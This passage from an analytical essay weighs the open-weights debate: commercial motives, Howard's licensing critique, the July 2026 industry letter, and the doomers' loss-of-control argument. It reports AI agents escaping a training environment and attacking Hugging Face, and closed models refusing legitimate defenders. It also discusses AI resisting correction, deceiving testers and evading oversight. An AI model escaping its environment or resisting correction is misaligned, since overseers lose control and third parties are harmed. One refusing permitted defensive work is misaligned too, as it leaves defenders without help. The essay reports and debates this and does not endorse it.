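Companies on both sides have lobbied for rules that suit them. O'Brien (2023), in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, described Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance, which promotes open AI, and the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. IBM's head of government affairs called the warnings about open models "a classic regulatory capture approach" and compared them with Microsoft's old campaign against open-source software. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had acknowledged in April 2023 that there were "near-term and commercial incentives against open source", although he also thought that a sufficiently powerful system would be too dangerous to publish.

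Later events fit the accusation less well. In 2024 Google and OpenAI joined Meta in opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. A company that wanted regulation to hold back smaller competitors might have welcomed the bill, though it might also have opposed it in the hope of a federal law it preferred. By April 2026, according to the Inquirer, Meta and OpenAI were both backing super PACs that attacked "doomers" and accused them of promoting regulation that would favour OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. LeCun had accused OpenAI itself of regulatory capture in 2023.

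OpenAI's position on open weights also changed. On 22 July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* noted that developers of closed models would benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Within days, OpenAI and Google had signed an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was then the only frontier laboratory to have declined to sign. That month Amodei also gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports AI safety, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Of the three companies LeCun named in 2023, Anthropic is now the one whose conduct best fits his accusation.

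Yet Anthropic's warnings may also have hurt the company. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count that found five of every 1,000 words in Anthropic's public statements in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. In June the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and critics said the company had helped bring about the ban. This shows that alarm is a risky way to make money, but it does not prove that Anthropic was sincere, because a firm that exaggerates danger for profit can also misjudge the result.

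### Anthropic and a ban on open weights

Amodei answered the accusation in a statement Anthropic published in late July 2026. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Some US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei opposed this, arguing that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and he acknowledged that a ban would shield US developers from competition.

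He also asked the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to deter large-scale *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He wanted mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt.

In the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) replied that these measures would achieve much of what a ban would. He accepted that the chip controls were not aimed at open models. But he argued that if testing detects dangerous abilities regardless of how a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds no safety and only holds back cheaper competitors. He also expected mandatory testing to become an expensive formality that only the largest companies could afford.

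Masnick is right that distillation matters commercially to Anthropic. The White House had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3, an open-weight competitor. But in arguing that the crackdown adds no safety, he overlooks Amodei's main stated worry, that an authoritarian government could secretly train a powerful model for its army and police. American tests would not catch a model that nobody submits, but making distillation harder might slow its development. The exemption for less capable models partly answers the worry about cost, since a developer able to train a frontier model can probably afford to test it. The exemption would be less help to a small group that modifies a powerful open model and wants to publish the result.

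A rule that applies to both open and closed models can still be harder for open models to meet. Suppose regulators test whether a model will help make a biological weapon. A closed model might pass because its developer blocks such requests, while an open model with the same knowledge might fail because anyone can remove its safeguards. Mandatory testing could then prevent open releases above some level of capability, even without a law against open weights. Amodei's denial is consistent with the proposals in his statement, but open-model advocates have reason to fear the effect of those proposals. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* called the statement ambiguous and observed that nobody admitted to leading a campaign for a ban.

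### Warnings without a commercial motive

The warnings are older than the companies. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023, when he was running a very valuable company, he said he did not think we would all go extinct. If commercial pressure changed his message, it made him more reassuring. A cynic could reply that alarm helped him attract money and staff early on, and that he dropped it once it became a burden.

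Most leaders of large technology companies have never warned that AI could cause human extinction. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018. Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. If talk of extinction were an obvious way to make money from AI, more of these leaders would probably have tried it.

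Some people have made sacrifices to warn about AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Pirate Wires (2026), which is hostile to effective altruism, reported that more than 1,200 OpenAI and Anthropic employees had signed a statement asking the White House to slow their companies down. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, two months before his shares vested. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had belonged to the movement before he joined the laboratories and that its network orchestrated the publicity, but he thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt. Commercial interest does not easily explain these cases, although an ideological movement could inspire such sacrifices.

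### The accusers' interests

The same test gives similar results for open-model advocates. When LeCun accused the laboratories of regulatory capture in 2023, he worked for Meta. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that Meta might want its models to become a standard platform, like Google's Android for phones, and then earn money from services built on them. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun's current company is building an alternative for industry to the language models Anthropic depends on.

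| Company | Policy it favours | How it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testing of capable models; curbs on distillation | Higher costs for cheaper competitors |
| Meta | Freedom to release open weights | Other developers build on its models |
| Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) | Few new rules for AI developers | Lower costs for the start-ups it owns shares in |
| Nvidia | No restrictions on open weights | More organisations buy chips to run models |
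| Hugging Face | No restrictions on open weights | More models and users on its platform |

The Decoder defended LeCun on the grounds that he was eminent enough to choose his employer, so his statements should reflect his own beliefs, and that he might have inspired Meta's strategy. The defence is reasonable, but it also applies to Amodei, who left a senior post at OpenAI to found a company around his views on safety. People often choose work that fits their beliefs, so a match between someone's opinions and financial interests does not show which came first.

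### When a motive counts as evidence

Proof that someone has a selfish reason to make a claim can remove the weight of their word without making the claim less likely to be true. Suppose that you put the chance of some danger at 10%, and that an honest expert would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, you should raise your estimate to

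(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

If you then learn that the expert profits from warnings and would have given this one 95% of the time whether or not it was true, your estimate should return to 10%. It should not fall below that, because a warning you would have heard anyway is not evidence either way. Sacks and Andreessen go further when they treat the alarmists' motives as a reason to think AI is safe.

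The motive behind a claim matters less when other people can check the claim. Anyone can work through Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot, and it would be just as sound or unsound if a closed laboratory had paid him to write it. But when Anthropic told a Senate committee that the Chinese company Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it, most of the evidence was in Anthropic's own records, so its commercial interest is a good reason to ask for an independent check. The same is true when a developer says that an open model it has already decided to release is safe.

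Donors' funding also affects how much weight to give the number of people giving a warning. A donor who funds 50 organisations because they already fear AI has not corrupted any of them, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 groups chosen without regard to their views. Investors and companies that hire or fund people who favour open release create the same problem on the other side.

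## The argument that concentrated power is the greater danger

In the October 2023 post in which he accused the leading laboratories of lobbying, LeCun also wrote that if the campaign against open models succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he considered a catastrophe. On this view, the restrictions would cause a disaster even though they were meant to prevent one. The argument becomes stronger as AI becomes more capable, so the people who make it do not need to show that AI is weak.

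### Howard's case against licensing

Jeremy Howard gave the argument its fullest form in July 2023 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a response to the white paper "Frontier AI Regulation". The white paper proposed safety standards for frontier models and an authority to enforce them, possibly by licensing development. Many of its authors had links to OpenAI and Google, and one of them, Yo Shavit, helped Howard strengthen his criticism.

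Howard considers two possible futures. In the first, AI's abilities level off, and the proposed rules would at worst be unnecessary and protect established companies from competition, which he says "we can live with". In the second, AI becomes the most powerful technology in human history. He concentrates on the second because the rules were designed for it and he sees no reason to believe that the technology is near its limits. The house-cat claim would therefore weaken his case, because a monopoly on something less capable than a cat would not be dangerous. Elsewhere in the essay he does cite a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%, and he warns that "sci-fi scenarios" distract from immediate harms. Those passages support waiting before regulating, but his main argument does not depend on them.

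The argument begins with the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, just as nobody can make a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator who wants to rule out misuse must therefore keep the weights from the public and allow only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT. People inside the company that built the model keep full access. They can retrain it for any purpose and use it to build a better one, so their lead over everyone else grows.

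Howard then argues that enforcing such a rule would require surveillance. Weights are numbers that a thief can copy, and in 2023 thousands of companies and most governments could afford the roughly $100 million needed to train a leading model. He also expected volunteers to train models by linking their gaming computers over the internet. To stop them, governments would have to make every chip manufacturer build monitoring into its chips. Howard quotes Shavit's own conclusion that exhaustive enforcement would mean policing people's personal computers, which would be ethically unacceptable.

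Central control would also attract the wrong people. Anyone who wanted power but could not get the weights would try to rise within the companies that had them or the government departments that supervised them. A licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology, which might make the board the most powerful group in the world. Howard adds that large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.

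He proposes trusting the public instead, as Enlightenment thinkers did when they asked what would happen if everyone had an education and a vote. In his view, some people would misuse open models, but most would use them to create and protect, and experts everywhere could use the full power of AI to look for threats. He points out that open-source software once seemed crazy to many people and now runs most of the internet. Governments would still regulate high-risk uses of AI, punish people who did harm with it, and require disclosure when someone connected it to sensitive infrastructure.

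### Testing the steps

The surveillance step in Howard's argument is weaker for frontier models than for small ones. Howard's precedents, Folding@Home and SETI@Home, divided their work into pieces that home computers could finish separately. Machines training a single model must constantly exchange results, and home connections are thousands of times slower than those inside a data centre. A regulator could therefore inspect large data centres and ignore gamers. But as training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. A government that wanted to stop that ability from spreading would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, and Howard's objection would then apply in full.

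Howard says both that nobody can stop models from spreading and that restriction would leave a few people with overwhelming power. He reconciles these claims by predicting that models would leak to big companies, governments and organised crime, while law-abiding people had only the restricted service. That is plausible, but thousands of competing organisations would be less dangerous than the single dominant group he fears most.

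Publishing weights also removes only one source of inequality. Everyone gets the same model, but a company that can run a million copies at once has far more power than a university that can run ten. If computing capacity determines who dominates, open weights will not prevent domination, and governments would need other measures, such as competition law or public data centres.

Howard wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do nothing until somebody uses them. An incident in July 2026 is a counterexample. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI agents broke out of a training environment and attacked Hugging Face. The harm occurred during development, since developers have to run a model to train and test it. The incident also supports Howard's distrust of closed laboratories, because it began inside one.

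Howard gives no probability for his catastrophe. His claim that a licensing board could lead to a new feudalism is hard to test, as are the takeover scenarios that other advocates call science fiction. His scenario does have better precedents, since people have often abused concentrated power and no machine has ever taken over.

He also warns that bad rules can be impossible to undo once somebody profits from them, and cites the decades it took to remove lead from petrol. People who want restrictions make the same point about releasing model weights, since nobody can recall a published model. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, but if licence holders became as powerful as Howard expects, they might be able to block the repeal.

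### Mozilla's joint statement

Milder versions of the argument have won much wider support. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its signers called openness "an antidote, not a poison". They described the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to prevent society-wide harm as "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition.

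The statement collected 1,821 signatures. LeCun, Ng and Arthur Mensch of Mistral signed, and so did people with no obvious stake in selling models, including the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, the Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded a group that campaigns against biased algorithms. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, also signed. Schneier and Tang had signed the extinction statement five months earlier.

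They could consistently sign both, because Mozilla's text does not mention extinction or dismiss any danger. It acknowledges that malicious people can abuse open models, and that the signers disagree about how developers should manage and release them. It mainly opposes the extreme position that secrecy is the *only* path to safety. Someone could reject that position and still believe that a handful of the most capable models should stay closed. The broad support for the text therefore shows that many experts value openness, but it is little evidence of how many would publish the weights of a frontier model regardless of its capabilities.

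### Delangue and LeCun at the United Nations

Delangue took the argument to the UN Security Council in September 2026, at a meeting where Altman and Amodei also spoke. According to the French-language report *The Danger Is Asymmetry* (Goodtech, 2026), he said the main risk was a few private companies' monopoly on powerful models, not the power of the models themselves. He based much of his case on the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents carried out 17,600 malicious actions within hours. When Hugging Face's security staff asked closed models for help, the models refused because they could not distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. The staff turned instead to Nvidia's adapted version of GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model.

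Delangue also dismisses extinction risk. At a conference in Miami on 5 November, he put the probability of AI wiping out humanity close to zero and said the real danger was development behind closed doors, according to the Chinese-language report *Hugging Face Chief: AI "Doom Risk" Is Close to Zero* (Sina, 2026). The July incident complicates his argument because it shows that defenders can need open models, but also that AI agents can attack a company without any person intending it. Quartz reported that Delangue blamed engineering mistakes, which is compatible with both points.

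LeCun made his own appeal at the UN in June 2026. In the transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said he had told the Security Council much the same thing 18 months earlier, and that the message "didn't go very far back then". He now backs Tapestry, a project in which an international consortium would train a shared frontier model and each partner would build a version adapted to its own culture and industry. This would reduce countries' dependence on a few American and Chinese companies, but it would do less for citizens who have reason to fear concentrated power in their own government.

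Some heads of closed laboratories share the worry. Wheatley (2026) reported in August that Sam Altman feared control of AI could end up in too few hands.

### The industry letter of July 2026

The largest public defence of open weights was a letter published on 24 July 2026, a week after a Chinese company's release of Kimi K3 prompted officials in Washington to consider restrictions. No individual claimed to have written it. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, described Nvidia and Microsoft as its leaders, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, wrote that Microsoft had "shepherded" it. Jensen Huang's first post on X was about the letter.

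Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) was first issued with 25 signers, including Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that the three best-known absentees, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, stood to gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI had signed by the next day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. The Chinese-language report *Google, AMD, Cloudflare and Others Join* (iFeng, 2026) recorded 50 signers by 26 July, including Google. Amazon had not yet signed, which some observers attributed to its large investment in Anthropic, but it did so later. More than 270 organisations had joined by the time Microsoft closed the list, but Anthropic was not among them.

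Most of the letter is about economics. The signers argue that open weights create competition, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let start-ups and universities build on advanced models. Their argument about power is much less dramatic than Howard's. They want the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and describe a small number of closed models as single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect.

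They also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of released weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They do not call those risks fiction or mention doomers. Andreessen Horowitz is among the signers, three years after its co-founder called the idea of AI killing humanity a category error. But the only attacks the signers discuss are cyberattacks. They do not mention biological weapons, extinction or AI that acts against its operators, so they neither accept nor reject Hinton and Bengio's warnings.

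The signers ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which leaves room for restrictions later, and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". This second request implies waiting until somebody is hurt, or at least until the danger is convincingly demonstrated. Like LeCun's comparison with cars, it assumes that the first serious harm will be small. The signers argue against prohibition but don't address compulsory testing before release, which Amodei had proposed.

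Openness in the letter's sense can coexist with highly concentrated power. Goodtech reported in September that Nvidia, which sells chips for running models, had bought Hugging Face, the main platform for distributing open ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, pointed out that Xi Jinping had praised openness in AI at a Shanghai conference a week before the letter appeared. A government can support giving models away while keeping tight political control at home.

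### Whether wide access favours defenders

Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published three days after the letter, is the most serious challenge to the argument. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. His main worry, about authoritarian governments, is also a fear of concentrated power. But he disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

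His example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defenders with the same model would be slower, because they would have to develop, manufacture and distribute vaccines. He thinks this would take years even in the best case, as Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, had shown.

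This also exposes a gap in Howard's reasoning that most people are not "Bad Guys". Suppose 5 million people have access to a dangerous model, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to start a pandemic. The chance that at least one of them tries is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000,000 ≈ 99.3%

If only five companies have access and each has a 5% chance of abusing its power, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. These numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out that most attempts to start a pandemic would fail and that a rogue company could do more damage than most lone attackers. But a well-intentioned majority makes wide access safe only if it can stop or contain the few people who would misuse their access.

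Open-source software is a poor guide to the risks of open models. When a volunteer finds a flaw in a web server, the maintainers publish a correction, and everyone who installs it is safer. With an open model, the danger may be the information it can provide, and an attacker has no reason to install a safer version. CFG, a European think tank that wants both openness and safety, makes a similar distinction. The signers of the industry letter also assume that attackers already have advanced AI. That is reasonable when comparable models are in circulation, but the first open model with a new ability would give attackers that ability. The signers' argument therefore depends on marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what is already available.

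Howard had anticipated the biological example. He argued that if AI can find a way to misuse a laboratory device, it can also identify that device as something to protect. Governments could then secure equipment such as DNA printers, which he admitted would be a big job, though a much smaller one than restricting all the world's computers. This is the advocates' best answer, because such protection would work against every model, including stolen and foreign ones. But someone could download a new model in an afternoon, while replacing or modifying laboratory equipment around the world might take years. The answer therefore supports securing laboratories before releasing a model that could exploit them.

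Delangue would regulate what people do with models. The Next Web quoted his slogan, "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars." Yet governments do control some raw materials, such as enriched uranium, because punishing misuse afterwards would be too late. Whether a model's weights are more like steel or uranium depends on what the model can do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argued that no law can deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government concludes about it.

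The advocates have better evidence in cybersecurity, where defenders can fix software within days and Hugging Face needed a model that would not refuse to help. Closed developers could offer less restricted models to defenders they had vetted, but a company under attack could use one only if it had already been approved. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warned that restrictions might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. It recommended regulating models by capability and risk instead of openness alone.

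## The case made by those called doomers

Howard and Amodei both fear that some people will use AI to dominate others. Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky also fear that nobody will control a sufficiently capable AI, not even the company or government that owns it. Their argument makes four claims:

1. Developers may build AI that is better than people at most tasks.
2. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend.
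3. A capable AI with the wrong goals has reason to resist correction and gain power.
4. If it succeeds, people may not get a second try.

### Beyond human ability

*The Problem*, published by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI progress will not stop at human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. AlphaGo Zero, a program that began knowing nothing about the board game Go, surpassed every human player in three days. But Go is a favourable example, because a computer can play millions of games against itself under fixed rules, while an AI studying a virus still has to wait for cells to grow.

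The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he relies only on the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He expects improvement to level off eventually, but knows of no good reason for it to do so just below human ability. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop failing at problems such as adding one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could solve them.

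A dangerous AI would not have to match people at everything. In July 2024 Bengio argued in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that matching the best AI researchers would be enough. A company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of such a system nonstop, and they might produce something far more capable within months, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Nathan Lambert, a supporter of open models, expects much less from it. He wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that AI is superhuman at mathematics and software but weak at intuition and creativity, and that people would still slow progress when building models and dividing up resources. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that AI could conceivably cause extinction without ever reaching human level, though the systems of the day were too limited to do so.

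### Goals that nobody chose

MIRI's researchers say that developers "grow" an AI rather than design it. Hinton likewise said on *60 Minutes* that people designed the learning algorithm, which is a bit like designing the principle of evolution, but do not really understand how the resulting networks do what they do.

Researchers divide the problem of goals in two. *Outer alignment* means choosing a goal that would be safe for an AI to pursue, the kind of choice King Midas got wrong. *Inner alignment* means getting the AI to adopt the chosen goal. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because training adjusts what an AI does without determining its goals. Its researchers compare training to natural selection, as Soares does with his example of birth control. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until they invented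 junk food. Belrose and Pope would answer that developers have much finer control than evolution had.

An AI does not need feelings to pursue a goal stubbornly. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes, but never stops trying to win. MIRI expects any AI that can complete long and difficult projects to be similarly persistent, because such projects require getting around obstacles. Those obstacles include people who want to change its goal or switch it off, according to the argument known as instrumental convergence. Bengio describes a simpler route to the same danger, in which somebody deliberately gives an AI the goal of preserving itself, perhaps because they value intelligence more than humanity. Such an AI would have a reason to get rid of people once it could use robots for the physical work it depended on.

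The main disagreement with LeCun is over whether there may be no second try. He expects engineers to learn from failures, as they did with airliners. MIRI's researchers agree that AI developers normally work this way, but think some problems will appear only when an AI is capable enough to defeat its overseers, and developers would then have to solve them on the "first critical try". Tests on weaker systems might not help much. In MIRI's comparison, you cannot find out whether somebody would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

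A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, lists three questions the book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The third matters because weaker systems might cause visible but limited damage, giving people several warnings before they have to get a superhuman one right. Researchers at MIRI are less hopeful about such warnings. The first AIs that try to deceive their testers do it badly, and the researchers think this leads some observers to conclude that the behaviour is harmless.

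### From certainty to one in ten

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* sets out a similar argument as premises and a conclusion, then notes that whether it succeeds is a question of quantities, not logic. A person can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion, because all of them have to be true. The table shows the chance that all four claims above hold, if each has the same probability given the ones before it:

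| Probability of each claim | Probability of all four |
|---|---|
| 97% | 89% |
| 75% | 32% |
| 56% | 10% |
| 30% | 0.8% |

Modest disagreements about each claim therefore produce very different forecasts. The arithmetic is only a rough guide, because AI could also cause extinction in other ways, such as misuse, and dividing the argument into more steps can lower the result.

Yudkowsky and Soares are at the top of this range. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon, and it wants them to halt development. Its researchers still think people could in principle build safe superhuman AI one day, but not with present methods.

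Hinton has said he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, and he has said his lower estimates allow for the views of less worried colleagues.

Bengio gives no probability of his own in the 2024 essay. He argues that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend, and that those who see nothing to worry about should have to provide very strong evidence. He believes that scientists may find a way to do this, and that humanity could then benefit immensely.

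Amodei's position is the hardest to explain to outsiders. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman write in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that he and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because of concerns about safety. The company now builds some of the most capable models in the world. It argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. That reasoning is sound only if Anthropic's presence does more to make its competitors careful than to make them hurry. MIRI plainly thinks it does not, since it wants everyone to stop.

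### Replies to "science fiction" and "premature"

In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can learn little about the real world from a subject's popularity in fiction. Writers described heavier-than-air flight and travel to the moon before either happened. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, although his burned intensely for days instead of exploding all at once. Wells got the general idea right but the details wrong, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares also advise against using fictional AI as a guide. This answers one objection but does not show that AI is dangerous, since writers have also imagined plenty of machines that nobody ever built.

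A second reply is that some of what once sounded like science fiction has since happened. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio recalled that ChatGPT would have sounded like science fiction a few years earlier, and that he began to take the danger seriously when he thought about his children and grandchild. People who worried about loss of control had long predicted that AI systems would notice when they were being tested and try to deceive their testers. Researchers have since observed both behaviours in experiments. These observations count against the claim that such behaviours are fantasy. They are weaker evidence for extinction, because an AI can deceive a tester without being able to defeat humanity.

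Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer little evidence that everyone would die. The three have a stake in this, since they run an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. But their complaint is fair about the final step of the argument, because nobody can run an experiment to show that humanity would lose a contest with a superhuman AI. The earlier claims, about abilities, goals and resistance to correction, are much easier to test.

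Bengio has two answers to those who call regulation premature. Developers might reach human-level AI by adding some trick to current methods, so nobody can be sure it is far away. And laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up, so governments that wait for the danger to become obvious may be too late. In 2024 he accepted LeCun's point that chatbots reasoned and planned less well than people, but he drew a different conclusion. Most AI researchers, himself included, had expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away, and he thinks a field that was so wrong should not base its safety on a forecast. The surprise would also justify some humility about forecasts that disaster is close.

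He is also unpersuaded that talk of catastrophe harms efforts to deal with present injustices. He observes that people don't usually ask others to stop discussing climate change for the sake of child labourers, and that campaigners on catastrophic risk and on present injustices both want governments to oversee the AI industry.

### What Bengio concludes about open weights

Bengio wrote in 2024 that publishing model weights probably still did more good than harm to safety, because it let academics study models that did not yet seem capable of catastrophe. He expected this to change as AI approached human level, and wanted elected governments, not company executives, to decide at what point to stop. He compared publishing the weights of a dangerous model to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, which few people would want however much they valued open science.

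He also disputes LeCun's expectation that good people's AI would defeat bad people's AI, arguing that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee that the AI will behave well. Like Amodei, he thinks biological weapons favour the attacker. He argues that armies have rarely used them mainly because a pathogen might infect their own side, a risk that would not deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity.

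Bengio shares the advocates' fear that a few companies will become too powerful. He proposes putting representatives of the public on the companies' boards and giving trusted researchers controlled access to their models, with technical measures to stop the weights from leaking. The researchers could look for faults, but they could not keep a copy of a model that the company had withdrawn.

### Why a small chance can justify a large cost

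Most of these people do not think extinction is certain, and several think it is unlikely. They still favour costly precautions because of the size of the possible loss. Suppose that the world's 8 billion people face a 1% chance of extinction from AI, and that a safety law would reduce this by a tenth, to 0.9%. On average, the law would save

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8 million lives

Suppose that the law would also delay new medicines, causing 1 million deaths. It is then still worth passing, even though the chance that AI would kill everyone without it is only 1%. If that chance were one in a million, the law would save only 800 lives on average and would do far more harm than good. The lives saved would equal the lives lost at a risk of 1 in 800, or 0.125%.

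In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio recommends averaging over a range of estimates, for example from a poll of experts, when nobody knows the true probability. Someone who is 90% confident that the danger is zero but gives 10% weight to an estimate of 5% should act as if the risk were 0.5%, which is four times the break-even point in the example. So being fairly sure that the doomers are wrong is not enough to justify ignoring them.

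Critics object that this reasoning lets any imagined disaster dictate policy. If the loss is large enough, even the chance of an attack by Ng's hostile aliens would be a reason to switch off every radio transmitter on Earth. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the slightest chance of an infinite reward in heaven is supposed to outweigh everything else. Bengio replies that the case for precaution does not require infinite losses or tiny probabilities. He cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. He admits that such figures are subjective and should not drive policy alone, so the strength of his reply depends on how reliable the researchers' intuition is.

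A bigger difficulty is that precautions can also carry a small chance of catastrophe. Howard fears that licensing could lead to a new feudalism. If the safety law in the example added 0.1 percentage points to the risk of something as bad as extinction, that would cancel its whole benefit. Delay can be dangerous too. Critch and Krueger point out that safe and powerful AI might help prevent other disasters that threaten humanity. The argument from low probabilities is therefore a good one for safety research, which has few ways to go badly wrong, but a much weaker one for a worldwide halt until somebody has estimated the risks of enforcing it.

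### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, four days after the industry letter defending open weights, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk that AI would improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They added that society might need a way to gain time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

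The statement had 1,134 signers at its launch and 1,171 later. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Google's head of AI safety, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Leike, whose resignation from OpenAI had prompted LeCun's house-cat post, signed as an employee of Anthropic. Zhao, whose company had employed LeCun as chief AI scientist less than a year earlier, added a comment that frontier laboratories were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

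The signers wanted to make sure that the option to pause or slow down would exist. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) makes clear that they did not ask anyone to do either immediately. Pirate Wires' report that employees asked the White House to slow their companies down seems to refer to this statement, and therefore overstates it. The signers also did not mention extinction or propose restricting open weights, which helps explain how OpenAI could endorse the statement within days of signing the industry letter. The aims of the statement and the letter could still conflict later, because an agreement among a few large companies would no longer be enough to set the pace once a model that could automate AI research was available to download.

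The signatures are good evidence that worry about loss of control is common among people who build frontier models, including at Meta. They do not show how many employees were asked and declined, or how likely the signers think a catastrophe is. The comments range from a wish to be "intentional" about a technology like electricity to a warning of a "deadly race" that humanity must slow down to survive.

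### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. The people building AI, he wrote, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Constantin (2026) reported that the post passed 150 million views within two days, in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

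His criticism of the companies was narrower than many summaries suggest. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would have to cut corners in future. He called the word "doom" "kind of silly". He had given up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

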